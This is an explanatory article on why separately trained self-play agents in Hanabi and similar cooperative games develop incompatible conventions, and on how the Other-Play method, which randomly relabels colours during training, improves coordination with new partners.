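# Self-play conventions that fail with human partners in cooperative and mixed-motive games

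## Self-play, conventions and the games used to study them

Self-play trains game-playing programs by having one learning system control all the players and improve by playing with itself. In cooperative games, where the players win or lose together, it can produce teams that score very well but whose members fail with anyone else. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found an example in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and inform each other through a limited supply of hints. They trained several agents separately with the same self-play method and then paired them with each other. One agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner, from a different training run, had learned that the same hint meant "play your second card". Both agents did what had worked in their own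 training, but the partner kept the card it was supposed to discard and played one that the hint wasn't meant to recommend, which could lose the team a life.

An agent here is a program that chooses moves. Its *policy* is a function that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far in the game and returns a probability for each possible move. The *reward* is a number the agent receives during play, such as one point for each card correctly played. In a fully cooperative game, all players receive the same reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the average total reward per game. The policy is usually a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers that start at random values, so two runs of the same method can end with different policies.

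For a game with two players, let $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$ be the average total reward when the first player follows policy $\pi^1$ and the second follows $\pi^2$. Self-play looks for the pair of policies that maximizes $J$. If run A ends with the pair $(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$ and run B with $(\pi_B^1, \pi_B^2)$, then the *self-play score* of run A is $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$, where an agent plays with its training partner or a copy of itself. The *cross-play score*, which is not part of the training objective, is the average of mixed results such as $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$. Researchers measure it by pairing agents from separate runs without further training.

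### What a convention is

The colour hint worked, when it did, by convention. Most of the research discussed here takes that term, directly or indirectly, from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis begins with coordination problems, in which several people must each choose an action, the outcome depends on all their choices, and more than one combination of choices would suit everybody. His simplest example with many participants is driving. It matters little to drivers which side of the road they use as long as everyone uses the same one, but if some drive on the left and others on the right, everyone is in danger.

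On Lewis's first, rough definition, a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation is a convention if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone conforms to the regularity;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and general conformity solves it.

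Driving on the right in the United States and driving on the left in Britain both meet all three conditions. American police will fine someone who drives on the left, but Lewis thinks this makes no important difference, because he would drive on the left despite the fine if he expected other drivers to do so.

Lewis's account of where expectations come from carries over well to trained agents. He traces them to precedent. A driver in the United States has seen many cars, nearly all of them on the right, and expects other drivers to keep right too. A newcomer who had seen no traffic could not work out which side to drive on from the layout of the road. For an agent trained by self-play, the precedents are the games of its own training run, and a partner from another run has seen different games.

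A convention need not have everyone doing the same thing. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and it became the habit for the original caller to ring back while the other party waited. It would have worked almost as well for the other party to ring back while the original caller waited. Hint conventions in Hanabi also involve different roles, since one player gives the hint and the other acts on it.

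Lewis's later, stricter definition, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), requires that some alternative regularity would have served if nearly everyone had followed it, which captures the idea that conventions are arbitrary. It also requires that the conditions be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Taken literally, this is a demanding requirement for a neural network, and some philosophers think it is too demanding for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, and he argued that their language is still conventional. On Burge's view, the arbitrariness lies in the situation and its history, which fits software more easily than Lewis's definition does.

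Whether arbitrariness comes in degrees is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor for the view that a convention can be more or less arbitrary, depending partly on how likely it was to arise. This seems right for card games. Many groups might start pointing out cards that a partner can play, whereas a group that uses a colour to mean "discard your first card" could have given that colour almost any other meaning.

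Hanabi researchers use the word "convention" a little more loosely than Lewis did. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe conventions as regularities that give an action a meaning beyond its direct effect. This meaning helps only if the partner shares it. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) caution in *The Hanabi Challenge* that their learning agents do not store conventions as separate rules, and that an agent's "conventions" are a convenient abstraction from a policy that training shaped as a whole.

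### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Bard and colleagues proposed the game as a test for artificial intelligence and set out its full rules. The deck has 50 cards, ten in each colour: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. Each player holds five cards, or four when four or five people play, facing outwards so that everyone except the owner can see them.

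A player does one of three things on each turn.

- *Give a hint.* The player picks a teammate and a colour or a rank, and points out all the cards in that teammate's hand that match: "your first and third cards are red", or "your fourth card is a 3". The hint has to cover every matching card, and there has to be at least one. It costs one of the team's eight information tokens, and with no tokens left nobody can hint.
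- *Discard a card.* The card goes face up on the table, the player draws a new one, and the team recovers a token. This option is open only when the team has fewer than eight.
- *Play a card.* If the card is the next one its colour needs, it joins the stack, and a successful 5 also brings back a token if the team is short of one. If not, the card is lost and so is one of the team's three lives. Either way the player draws a replacement.

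The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when every player has had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The team scores a point for each card on the stacks, so the maximum is 25, though some deck orders make that score impossible.

Researchers differ over how to score a team that runs out of lives. The published rules give it zero, and *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) follows them. Much of the earlier research let the team keep the points it had. Hu and colleagues did the same when they tested agents with people, because they thought it better suited a first meeting between strangers. Depending on the rule, a pair that places 18 cards and then loses its last life by misreading a hint scores either 18 or zero, and partners with different conventions are likely to misread hints. Average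 scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same rule.

A hint carries two kinds of information. *Grounded information* is what an action reveals under the rules alone, without any inference about why the partner chose it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who learns that a card is green. This information is grounded because it is true whoever gave the hint and whatever their reason. If the players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play it", and this second meaning depends entirely on the agreement.

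Bard and colleagues show by counting that grounded information alone is not enough to play the game perfectly. The team starts with eight hint tokens and can recover at most 17 by discarding. Of the 50 cards, 25 should end up on the stacks, and two players still hold ten cards between them when the deck runs out. Each player can then play at most one more card, so at least eight of those ten are surplus cards that never get discarded, which leaves 50 − 25 − 8 = 17. Completed stacks yield four more useful tokens, since the game is over when the fifth is completed. That makes at most 29 hints, and fewer with more players, to identify 25 cards by both colour and rank. A single hint can touch several cards, but there are still too few hints. Good teams therefore have to infer more from each hint than it states, and also draw information from plays and discards, which everyone sees. Even beginners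 do some of this when they play a card that a hint has only partly identified, reasoning that their teammate probably would not have mentioned it otherwise.

The rules also treat all five colours alike. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck, the hints and the stacks would leave the game unchanged. Such a renaming is called a relabelling or a symmetry.

### Diplomacy and Overcooked

In Hanabi the players want exactly the same thing. In a *mixed-motive game* their interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example in this research is the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which can support one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 wins outright.

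Diplomacy has no dice, and every unit is equally strong. The players write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so nobody can wait to see what a neighbour does. A lone unit cannot push another out of a province. It needs *support* from a neighbouring unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack, making it two against one. Units can also support a defence, and they can support another power's units. Since each power begins with only three or four units, it rarely gets far without help from a rival. The players talk before they write their orders, but the rules don't require them to keep their promises. A player can promise support in the spring and order an attack instead, and the ally finds out only when the orders are revealed. *Full-press* Diplomacy allows this negotiation. *No-press* Diplomacy forbids all messages, so players can show their intentions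 only through their moves.

Lewis's definition fits such a game less well, because it requires everyone to have approximately the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Critics have argued that this requirement is too narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the economist Robert Sugden in which two people want the same object and each can fight or give way. The rule "whoever already has it fights, the other gives way" is stable, although each would like the other to give way every time. Diplomacy players' habits about whom to trust, or which borders to leave empty, may be conventions of this kind. The players' interests partly conflict, but a player who does not know these habits will still misjudge the others.

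Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019) adapted Overcooked from a popular video game in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks fetch onions, put three in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve as many soups as they can before time runs out. Both receive the same reward for each soup. If both try to step onto the same square, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024).

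### Unfamiliar partners

Two research problems concern partners who have not met before, and they are easily confused. *Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of choosing a learning rule so that agents trained separately with it cooperate at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues pose it as a question for designers who cannot consult each other about the finished product. If several firms build self-driving cars that will meet on the road, which learning rule should they all agree to use? The cars have no time to learn about each other, but each firm may assume that the others used the same rule.

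*Ad hoc teamwork* drops that assumption, so the partners may have been built or trained in any way, and they may be people. In an older example, a robot joins a group of other robots to play football. Researchers often let the newcomer learn about its teammates during play, and Bard and colleagues recommend first showing an agent ten games that its future teammates played among themselves. Playing with a person is ad hoc teamwork, since nobody trained the person with the designers' rule. Success at zero-shot coordination does not guarantee success with people, but cross-play between separately trained agents is much cheaper than a trial with volunteers. Hu and colleagues use it as a stand-in, reasoning that agents that cannot cooperate with agents trained the same way are unlikely to cooperate with strangers.

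Methods that try to close the gap often use *best responses*. A best response to a partner is the policy that scores highest with that partner while the partner's policy stays fixed. A best response to a set of partners is the policy with the highest average score across them.

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to imitate people, using records of human games. The network receives what a player had seen before a move and predicts that move, and training adjusts it towards the move the player made. The game's score plays no direct part in training.

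A *human proxy* is a trained agent that stands in for human partners in tests, because testing with real volunteers is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce. It can be a clone or, as in the work of Dizdarević and colleagues, a clone that has had further training.

Further training for a higher score can carry a clone away from human habits, and the usual remedy is a penalty based on the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For two policies $p$ and $q$ that assign probabilities to the moves $a$ in the same position, it is

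$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

The sum is zero when the two policies agree exactly, and it becomes large when $p$ often chooses moves that $q$ almost never makes. It also depends on the order of the policies. If $p$ splits its choices evenly between two moves and $q$ splits them 90 to 10, the divergence from $p$ to $q$ is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms), and the divergence from $q$ to $p$ is about 0.37. Dizdarević and colleagues use the clone as $p$ and the agent in training as $q$, so the penalty is largest when the agent neglects moves that people commonly make. A weight between 0 and 1 sets how much this penalty counts against the score. When a planner is penalized in this way for departing from a human-imitating policy, that policy is called its *anchor policy*.

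## Why a perfect joint score leaves behaviour open

A self-play score measures how well two particular policies play together. Suppose training runs A and B each produce a pair that scores a perfect 25 in Hanabi, so $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2) = J(\pi_B^1, \pi_B^2) = 25$. A team with one policy from each run could still have a score $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$ anywhere from 0 to 25.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, give an example in which two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One training run may settle on *a* for both players and another on *b*. Both pairs earn the maximum, so further testing within each pair would not reveal a difference between them. If a player from one run meets a player from the other, both score zero, although each plays a strategy that was optimal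 with its training partner.

### Why chess and two-player poker are different

Self-play owes much of its reputation to chess, Go and two-player poker. These are *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If two pairs are trained separately on such a game and each reaches a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, then swapping players between the pairs does no harm.

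The proof takes one line. Let $u$ be the first player's payoff, which the second player wants to keep low, and suppose that $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x,y) \le u(x,y') \le u(x',y') \le u(x',y) \le u(x,y).$$

The first step holds because the second player, facing $x$, cannot lower the payoff by switching from $y$ to $y'$. The second holds because the first player, facing $y'$, cannot raise it by switching from $x'$ to $x$. The remaining two steps repeat the argument with the equilibria swapped. Since the chain starts and ends with the same number, all the payoffs in it are equal. A player using a policy from one equilibrium therefore loses nothing when the opponent uses a policy from the other. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable, and they call the common payoff the *value* of the game. An equilibrium policy secures at least this value against any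 opponent, because the equilibrium opponent already minimises the player's payoff.

In a cooperative game, where both players want $u$ to be high, the same definition guarantees much less. It implies that the mixed teams' scores, $u(x', y)$ and $u(x, y')$, are no higher than the equilibrium scores, but it sets no lower limit on them.

Bard and colleagues also point out that players who share an equilibrium may share a bad one. If nobody in a Hanabi team tries to convey anything through hints and nobody pays attention to them, a single player gains nothing by starting to signal, since the others would ignore it, or by starting to pay attention, since nobody else is signalling. A high self-play score does rule this out for the pair that earned it.

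### The lever game

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to show that the best policy for a trained pair can be the wrong one for strangers. Two players each choose a lever at the same time without communicating. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Choosing different levers scores nothing.

Self-play trains a pair of agents to maximise their joint score, so they settle on one of the nine levers that score 1.0. Which one depends on the random start of training. Two agents from separate runs therefore choose the same lever with probability 1/9, and their expected score is about 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one a stranger can single out from the rules alone, and two strangers who both choose it score 0.9 every time.

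Compromise doesn't help. Suppose both strangers choose the odd lever with probability $p$ and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. Their expected score is

$$0.9\,p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9},$$

which is 0.11 at $p = 0$, about 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$. The odd lever would in fact remain the best choice for strangers at any payment above 1/9. A method that succeeds in finding the best-scoring pair will never choose it, however, because a trained pair can always get 1.0 elsewhere. Hu and colleagues ran self-play on the game with 30 different random starts, and the agents reached 1.0 in training and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

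All this assumes that the nine levers have no distinguishing features that both players could use to coordinate. In a real room, two people might both go for the lever nearest the door. Game theorists have long studied such *focal points*, and the usual example is Thomas Schelling's question about where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave them out, so their agents share only the rules of the game.

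### One Hanabi policy, 120 versions

The nine equal levers have a counterpart in Hanabi's colours. Let $\phi$ be a relabelling that swaps the colours around, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be the policy that does in the relabelled game exactly what $\pi$ does in the original. If $\pi$ hints red in some position, $\phi(\pi)$ hints whatever colour red has become in the matching position. Because the game itself is unchanged, relabelling both partners in the same way cannot affect their score:

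$$J(\phi(\pi^1), \phi(\pi^2)) = J(\pi^1, \pi^2).$$

Five colours can be arranged in $5! = 120$ ways, counting the original. A pair that averages 24 points therefore has up to 119 relabelled versions that also average exactly 24, so the self-play objective does not favour any of them.

The equation does not cover $J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$, where only one partner is relabelled. Suppose a two-player team uses each of the five colours to tell a partner which of their five cards to play, with red for the first card, yellow for the second, and so on. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a convention of this type, in which "blue" gets the partner to play the first card from the left. Now pair one member of the team with a player who uses the same scheme with the colours shuffled at random. On average, one colour in five keeps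 its meaning. No colour keeps its meaning in 44 of the 120 possible shuffles, and all five do in only one.

Relabelling the colours does no harm to a policy that treats them all alike, because all 120 versions are the same policy. *Other-Play*, the training method that Hu and colleagues propose, rewards policies for coming close to treating colours alike. But agents can still differ in what their hints mean. One may use colour hints to signal discards while another uses them to signal plays, and renaming the colours cannot turn one scheme into the other.

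### Games with more than two players

Interchangeability is a property of two-player zero-sum games, yet self-play has also produced programs that outperformed professionals at poker tables with more than two players. MacQueen and Wright looked for the structural feature that makes this possible. They measure the risk to a player $i$ by *vulnerability*, the gap between the payoff with the training partners' strategies and the payoff if the other players switch to whichever strategies are worst for $i$:

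$$\mathrm{Vul}_i = u_i(s_i, s_{-i}) - \min_{s'_{-i}} u_i(s_i, s'_{-i}).$$

Here $s_i$ is the player's own strategy, which stays fixed, and $s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's.

Their result concerns games that nearly break up into two-player contests. In a *polymatrix game*, each player in effect plays a separate game against each of the others, uses the same strategy in all of them and adds up the payoffs. If the payoffs in each small game also sum to a constant, each small game is as good as zero-sum. Most games don't have this form, so MacQueen and Wright measure how far a game is from it. The number $\delta$ is the largest difference between any player's real payoff and the payoff in a polymatrix game chosen to approximate it. A second number, $\gamma$, is the most that any player could gain in one of the small games by changing strategy there, when the players as a group are at or near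 an equilibrium of the whole. With $n$ players,

$$\mathrm{Vul}_i \le (n-1)\gamma + 2\delta.$$

A three-player game called Offense-Defense shows why $\gamma$ is needed. One player can relax or defend, and the other two can each attack that player or attack one another. In one equilibrium, the first player relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets zero. Neither attacker gains by switching to attack the relaxed player, because the attacker would win $\beta$ from that player but lose $\beta$ to the rival. But new opponents might both attack the relaxed player, and that player would then lose $2\beta$. The game is exactly polymatrix, so $\delta = 0$, but $\gamma = \beta$, and the bound is $2\beta$, equal to the full loss.

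MacQueen and Wright tested the bound on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained 900 sets of strategies by self-play and compared them in 30 groups of 30. Among these strategies, $\delta$ averaged 0.009 and $\gamma$ averaged 0.004, which puts the bound at about 0.026. Even the largest actual losses were smaller than that. They conjecture that full Texas hold 'em is similar, though it is too large to check.

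They then ran self-play on a toy version of Hanabi with three players. The dealer picks hand A or hand B, and only the first player sees which. That player sends one of two signals, and the other two must both choose the action that fits the hand. All three get 1 if both choose correctly and 0 otherwise. In some of the 30 runs, the players learned that the first signal means A, and in others that it means B. In the worst mixed teams, a player lost almost the whole payoff of 1. The approximation gave $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma \approx 0$, hence a bound of 1.

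That agreement between bound and outcome is not very impressive, because the bound would have been 1 or less for any game with payoffs between 0 and 1. The best approximation the procedure found was a game that pays everyone 0.5 whatever happens, and every game with payoffs in that range lies within 0.5 of it. The experiment does show that a game with two signals and two hands is enough for separate runs to become incompatible. The theorem also covers only learning algorithms that minimize regret, meaning that in the long run a player could not have done better with any single fixed strategy. There is generally no proof that the neural networks that play full Hanabi meet this condition, so the evidence for them has to come from matches. The same is true for Diplomacy, where MacQueen and Wright note that a self-play agent did well against its copies and poorly against human-like players.

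### How a hint acquires its meaning

In full Hanabi, what a training run settles is a whole code. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayes' rule to show how such a code depends on the sender. Let $B(\tau)$ be the probability that the receiver assigns to a possible course of the game $\tau$, including the cards that the receiver can't see. When the sender takes action $u$, the receiver's new belief should be

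$$P(\tau \mid u) = \frac{\pi(u \mid o(\tau))\,B(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \pi(u \mid o(\tau'))\,B(\tau')},$$

where $o(\tau)$ is what the sender would have observed in that case and $\pi$ is the sender's policy. The receiver can work out everything else from the rules and the game so far, but $\pi$ comes only from experience with this sender.

How the receiver should respond to a hint depends on when the sender would give it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 30% chance that its second card is playable, and the sender then gives a green hint about another card. If this sender gives that hint 80% of the time when the second card is playable and 5% of the time when it isn't, the chance that the card is playable rises to $0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035)$, or about 87%, and the receiver should play it. If a different sender gives the hint 10% of the time whether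 or not the second card is playable, the grounded information is the same, but the chance stays at 30% and playing the card will probably lose a life.

In self-play, the sender's habits and the receiver's responses develop together. Early in training, both are close to random. If the receiver happens to play its second card slightly more often after a green hint, the sender scores more by hinting green when that card is playable. The receiver then scores more by playing its second card after a green hint. After enough games, the hint's meaning is fixed, and neither side can change it alone without losing points.

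The players also cannot revise the code one hint at a time, because its parts depend on each other. Bard and colleagues observe that a partner's response to a signal depends on all the other situations in which the sender uses it. Even silence can be informative. If a team always points out playable cards, a player who receives no hint can infer that none of their cards is playable.

Learning agents also have to experiment, which interferes with the code. A common method makes the agent take a random move with some small probability $\epsilon$ and its preferred move otherwise. A partner who sees a random hint draws a false conclusion from it, and if all moves were random, hints would convey only their grounded content. Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) avoids this problem during training by showing the partner the agent's preferred move as well as the possibly random move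 that the game carries out. After training, the agent stops experimenting and always makes its preferred move, so the partner no longer needs the extra input.

They first tried this on a two-step card game in which a pair can always get 8 points without communicating, and 10 if the first player's move reveals that player's card. Over 100 runs, the extra input raised the average from about 9.5 to 9.97. In two-player Hanabi, where a team that loses all its lives scores zero, the best of 13 SAD runs averaged 24.01 points and played a perfect game 52% of the time. SAD thus makes it easier for two agents to build a precise code and read it accurately, but it does not favour a code that agents in another run would also arrive at.

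### Separately trained agents in the same team

In 2019, Bard and colleagues had already paired agents from separate training runs. They ran a method called the Actor-Critic-Hanabi-Agent, or ACHA, 50 times on the two-player game, with the same settings but different random starts. They took the ten best agents and added the best agent from Rainbow, a different learning method, which used far fewer training moves. Every agent then played 1,000 games with every other.

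The agents averaged 20 points or more when playing with copies of themselves. Their scores dropped sharply with other agents, and some scored practically nothing with any partner but their own copy. Results were similar in the four-player version, in which one agent joined three copies of another. Bellemare, a member of the project, described the change as "from near-perfect to near-zero" in the project announcement, *A Cooperative Benchmark*. "Near-perfect" slightly overstates the agents' performance, since even the best ACHA agent completed all five stacks in only 15% of its two-player games.

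The drop was steeper partly because a team that ran out of lives scored zero, which Bard and colleagues say matters a good deal when partners misread each other. It was also steeper because neither learning method could use the ten sample games that Bard and colleagues recommend showing a newcomer. The agents could not adapt, so the scores show only whether their conventions happened to match.

Pairing ACHA agents with SmartBot, a hand-written program, went worse. SmartBot works out its own cards by assuming that everybody plays as it does. When a partner doesn't, SmartBot can conclude that a card in its hand has no possible identity. SmartBot crashed in every trial game, and after some simple repairs the teams scored zero.

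Agents that score well in self-play can still play badly with other partners. In 2020, Hu and colleagues trained 12 SAD agents, three from different random starts for each of four network designs, which differed in their number of layers and the connections between them. The agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play. When they paired each agent with the other 11, for 10,000 games per pairing, the average was 2.52. Leaving out the agent that did worst with others raised that average only to 3.02.

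The size of the drop depends heavily on how different the agents are. Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their random start and found an average cross-play score of 14.12. Two simpler self-play methods scored 13.55 and 7.70 in the same test. From the agents that Hu and Foerster had released, Hu and colleagues picked one for its strong cross-play. It scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random start. Varying the network as well as the start seems to make agents play more differently, although the two teams' training also differed in other ways. The 2.52 score is therefore a poor guide to how SAD agents score together in general. In all these experiments, though, the self-play score did not indicate how large the loss would be.

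Yu and colleagues also tested whether the loss follows from disagreement about moves. In the positions that arose when an agent played with a new partner, they counted how often the new partner made the move that the training partner would have made. Across 900 pairings of 30 agents, scores rose almost linearly with agreement. The correlations for the three methods lay between 0.874 and 0.905, so agreement accounts for roughly 76 to 82% of the variation in scores. We can't tell from these correlations which disagreements lower scores the most. Two partners could differ over many harmless discards and still agree on the hints that matter.

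### Why predicting cards helps

Hu and colleagues trained another 12 agents that, while learning to play, also had to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or, as far as they could tell, neither. These agents scored 24.09 in self-play, only 0.12 more than plain SAD, but they scored 17.65 in cross-play, about 15 points more. Without the weakest agent, the cross-play score was 21.09. Adding Other-Play raised the full group's cross-play score to 22.07.

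Hu and colleagues' explanation is that the task encourages agents to act on grounded information and on predictions they are confident of. The correct answers come from the actual cards, which are the same for every training run, so all the agents have a common subject for their hints. An agent that has learned to track whether its cards are playable may have less use for a rule such as "green means play the second card".

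This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and an agent could equally well use a private code to make its predictions. Hu and Foerster had introduced card prediction to improve self-play, where it raised scores in the two-player game and lowered them with three, four or five players. Self-play scores alone would not have shown its largest benefit.

### Reading conventions from the agents' responses

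Researchers can partly recover an agent's conventions by recording what happens after each kind of hint. Hu and colleagues had agents play 1,000 games with their own copies and tabulated how often each action by one player led to each action by the other on the next turn, such as how often a hint of the fifth colour led to a discard of the first card. They made these tables for the SAD agent that cooperated best with the others and for its worst partner. Comparing the two tables reveals the misread colour hint described earlier, which leads to a discard in one and a play in the other. The pair was chosen as an extreme case, and the tables average over all sorts of positions, so they would not clearly show the meaning of a hint that depends on the situation.

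Bard and colleagues published similar tables for ACHA and Rainbow. In one ACHA agent's table, a colour hint of any colour led the partner to discard its fourth card around 40% of the time, though that discard made up only about 10% of all moves. Another ACHA agent used different colours to indicate which card to play. If the second agent hints a colour to get a card played, the first will often discard its fourth card instead. If the first hints a colour to get a discard, the second may play a card, which can lose the team a life.

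The Rainbow agents are an exception, because separate runs of that method learned nearly the same strategy. They seldom hinted colours. In the tables for two of them, the partner played its newest card 47 to 54% of the time after a hint of rank 1, 2 or 3. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons for the similarity: Rainbow's memory holds only the last action, which limits the strategies it can learn, and its early training consists mostly of lost games, which may give every run much the same starting point.

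Although the Rainbow agents agreed across runs, they were not good partners in general. The best of them also did badly with the ACHA agents. *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found that Rainbow agents trained by self-play cooperate poorly even with simple rule-based players they had not trained with.

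## Other-Play: training with relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop training from rewarding arbitrary codes. Training can pair the agent with partners that have made different arbitrary choices, so a code that works only when both partners have made the same choice stops earning points. The designer only has to specify which choices are arbitrary, without records of human games or a model of how people play.

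### What counts as a relabelling

Researchers usually describe a cooperative game with hidden information as a *Dec-POMDP*, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. The description lists the game's states $s$ and the players' actions $a$ and observations $o$. It also gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that the next state is $s'$, the reward $R(s', a, s)$ for that step, and the probability $O(o \mid s, a, i)$ that player $i$ observes $o$.

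A relabelling $\phi$ renames the states, the actions and the observations, giving each exactly one new name, in such a way that the rules stay the same:

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a),$$
$$R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$
$$O(\phi(o) \mid \phi(s), \phi(a), i) = O(o \mid s, a, i).$$

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can move up, down, left or right in a room with its goal in the centre. Flipping the room top to bottom is a relabelling if "up" and "down" are also swapped. If the goal were in a corner, the same flip would move the reward to a different square, and the second equation would not hold.

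In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues use the 120 permutations of the five colours as their set of relabellings, $\Phi$. Ranks can't be relabelled in this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2 and the deck has more 1s than 5s.

### The Other-Play objective

Self-play maximizes $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play relabels the second policy at random, with every relabelling equally likely, and looks for the pair with the highest average score:

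$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)).$$

A small game from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, shows the difference. Two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the number in the matching row and column:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

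Self-play settles on both players choosing the first action or both choosing the second, and scores 2. These two actions are interchangeable, and swapping them is the only relabelling that changes anything. Under Other-Play, a player who always chooses the first action therefore has a partner who chooses the first action half the time and the second otherwise. They score 2 when their actions match and −2 when they don't, for an average of $(2 - 2)/2 = 0$. Two players who always choose the third action score 1 with or without the swap, so Other-Play selects the third action. It picks the 0.9 lever in the lever game for the same reason.

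The objective relabels only one of the two players, which may look lopsided. Hu and colleagues prove that the result is the same as if each player independently drew a relabelling before the game and kept it to the end. The proof uses two lemmas:

1. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged, as with the 120 versions of a Hanabi policy.
2. Combining one fixed relabelling with each relabelling in $\Phi$ gives back the whole of $\Phi$, with each member appearing exactly once. If a dealer first swaps red and blue and then applies each of the 120 colour orders in turn, the results are again the 120 colour orders.

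The proof is then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)) &= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1(\phi_2(\pi^2))) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)) \\
&= J(\pi^1_\Phi, \pi^2_\Phi).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies an extra random relabelling $\phi_1$ to both players, which Lemma 1 allows. In the second line, $\phi_1$ followed by a random $\phi_2$ is another random relabelling by Lemma 2, so the second player's relabelling no longer depends on the first player's. In the last line, $\pi^i_\Phi$ is the *uniform mixture*, the policy of a player who picks one relabelled version of $\pi^i$ at random and follows it for the whole game.

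In the three-action game, for example, if each player tosses a coin to choose between the first two actions, they match half the time and again score zero on average.

### The best rule for designers who cannot confer

Suppose two designers face the zero-shot coordination problem, and each one's payoff is the score their finished agents get together. Hu and colleagues claim that if both designers use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another learning rule, and that no other equilibrium between learning rules gives a higher payoff.

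The argument for Other-Play assumes that the agents' designers share no names for the game's states and actions. Without shared names, a learning rule must be equally likely to produce a policy or any of its relabelled versions. Under any such rule, the partner in effect faces a uniform mixture of these versions, and Other-Play finds the mixtures that score highest when paired with each other.

This assumption is strong enough to exclude some conventions that would work between separately trained agents. If both designers' software listed Hanabi's colours in the same order, the designers could agree that the first colour on the list means "discard your first card", and their agents would understand each other perfectly. Such conventions are excluded because a partner who has never seen the list could not follow them. The argument also assumes that the designers know all the relabellings and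 that there is a single best policy.

### A private colour scheme for each agent

Other-Play takes little extra programming. At the start of each training game, each agent receives its own random permutation of the colours, and the software translates everything the agent sees and does. Suppose red appears as blue to agent A and as green to agent B. If A hints "blue", the software passes the hint to the game as red, and B learns which of its cards are "green".

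B can still use the hint in the ordinary way. B's colour scheme stays the same throughout the game, so the hinted cards belong on the stack that B sees as green. But A cannot use blue as a secret signal for "discard your first card", because the colour B sees in place of A's blue changes from game to game. Hu and colleagues compare the method to *domain randomization*, in which an engineer varies, for example, the camera angle during training so that an object detector learns to ignore it.

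The learning algorithm stays the same, so designers can add Other-Play to any self-play method. Hu and colleagues added it to SAD, using the same four network designs as their plain SAD agents. The average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32, or to 18.28 without the weakest agent. The self-play score barely changed, at 23.93. With card prediction, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

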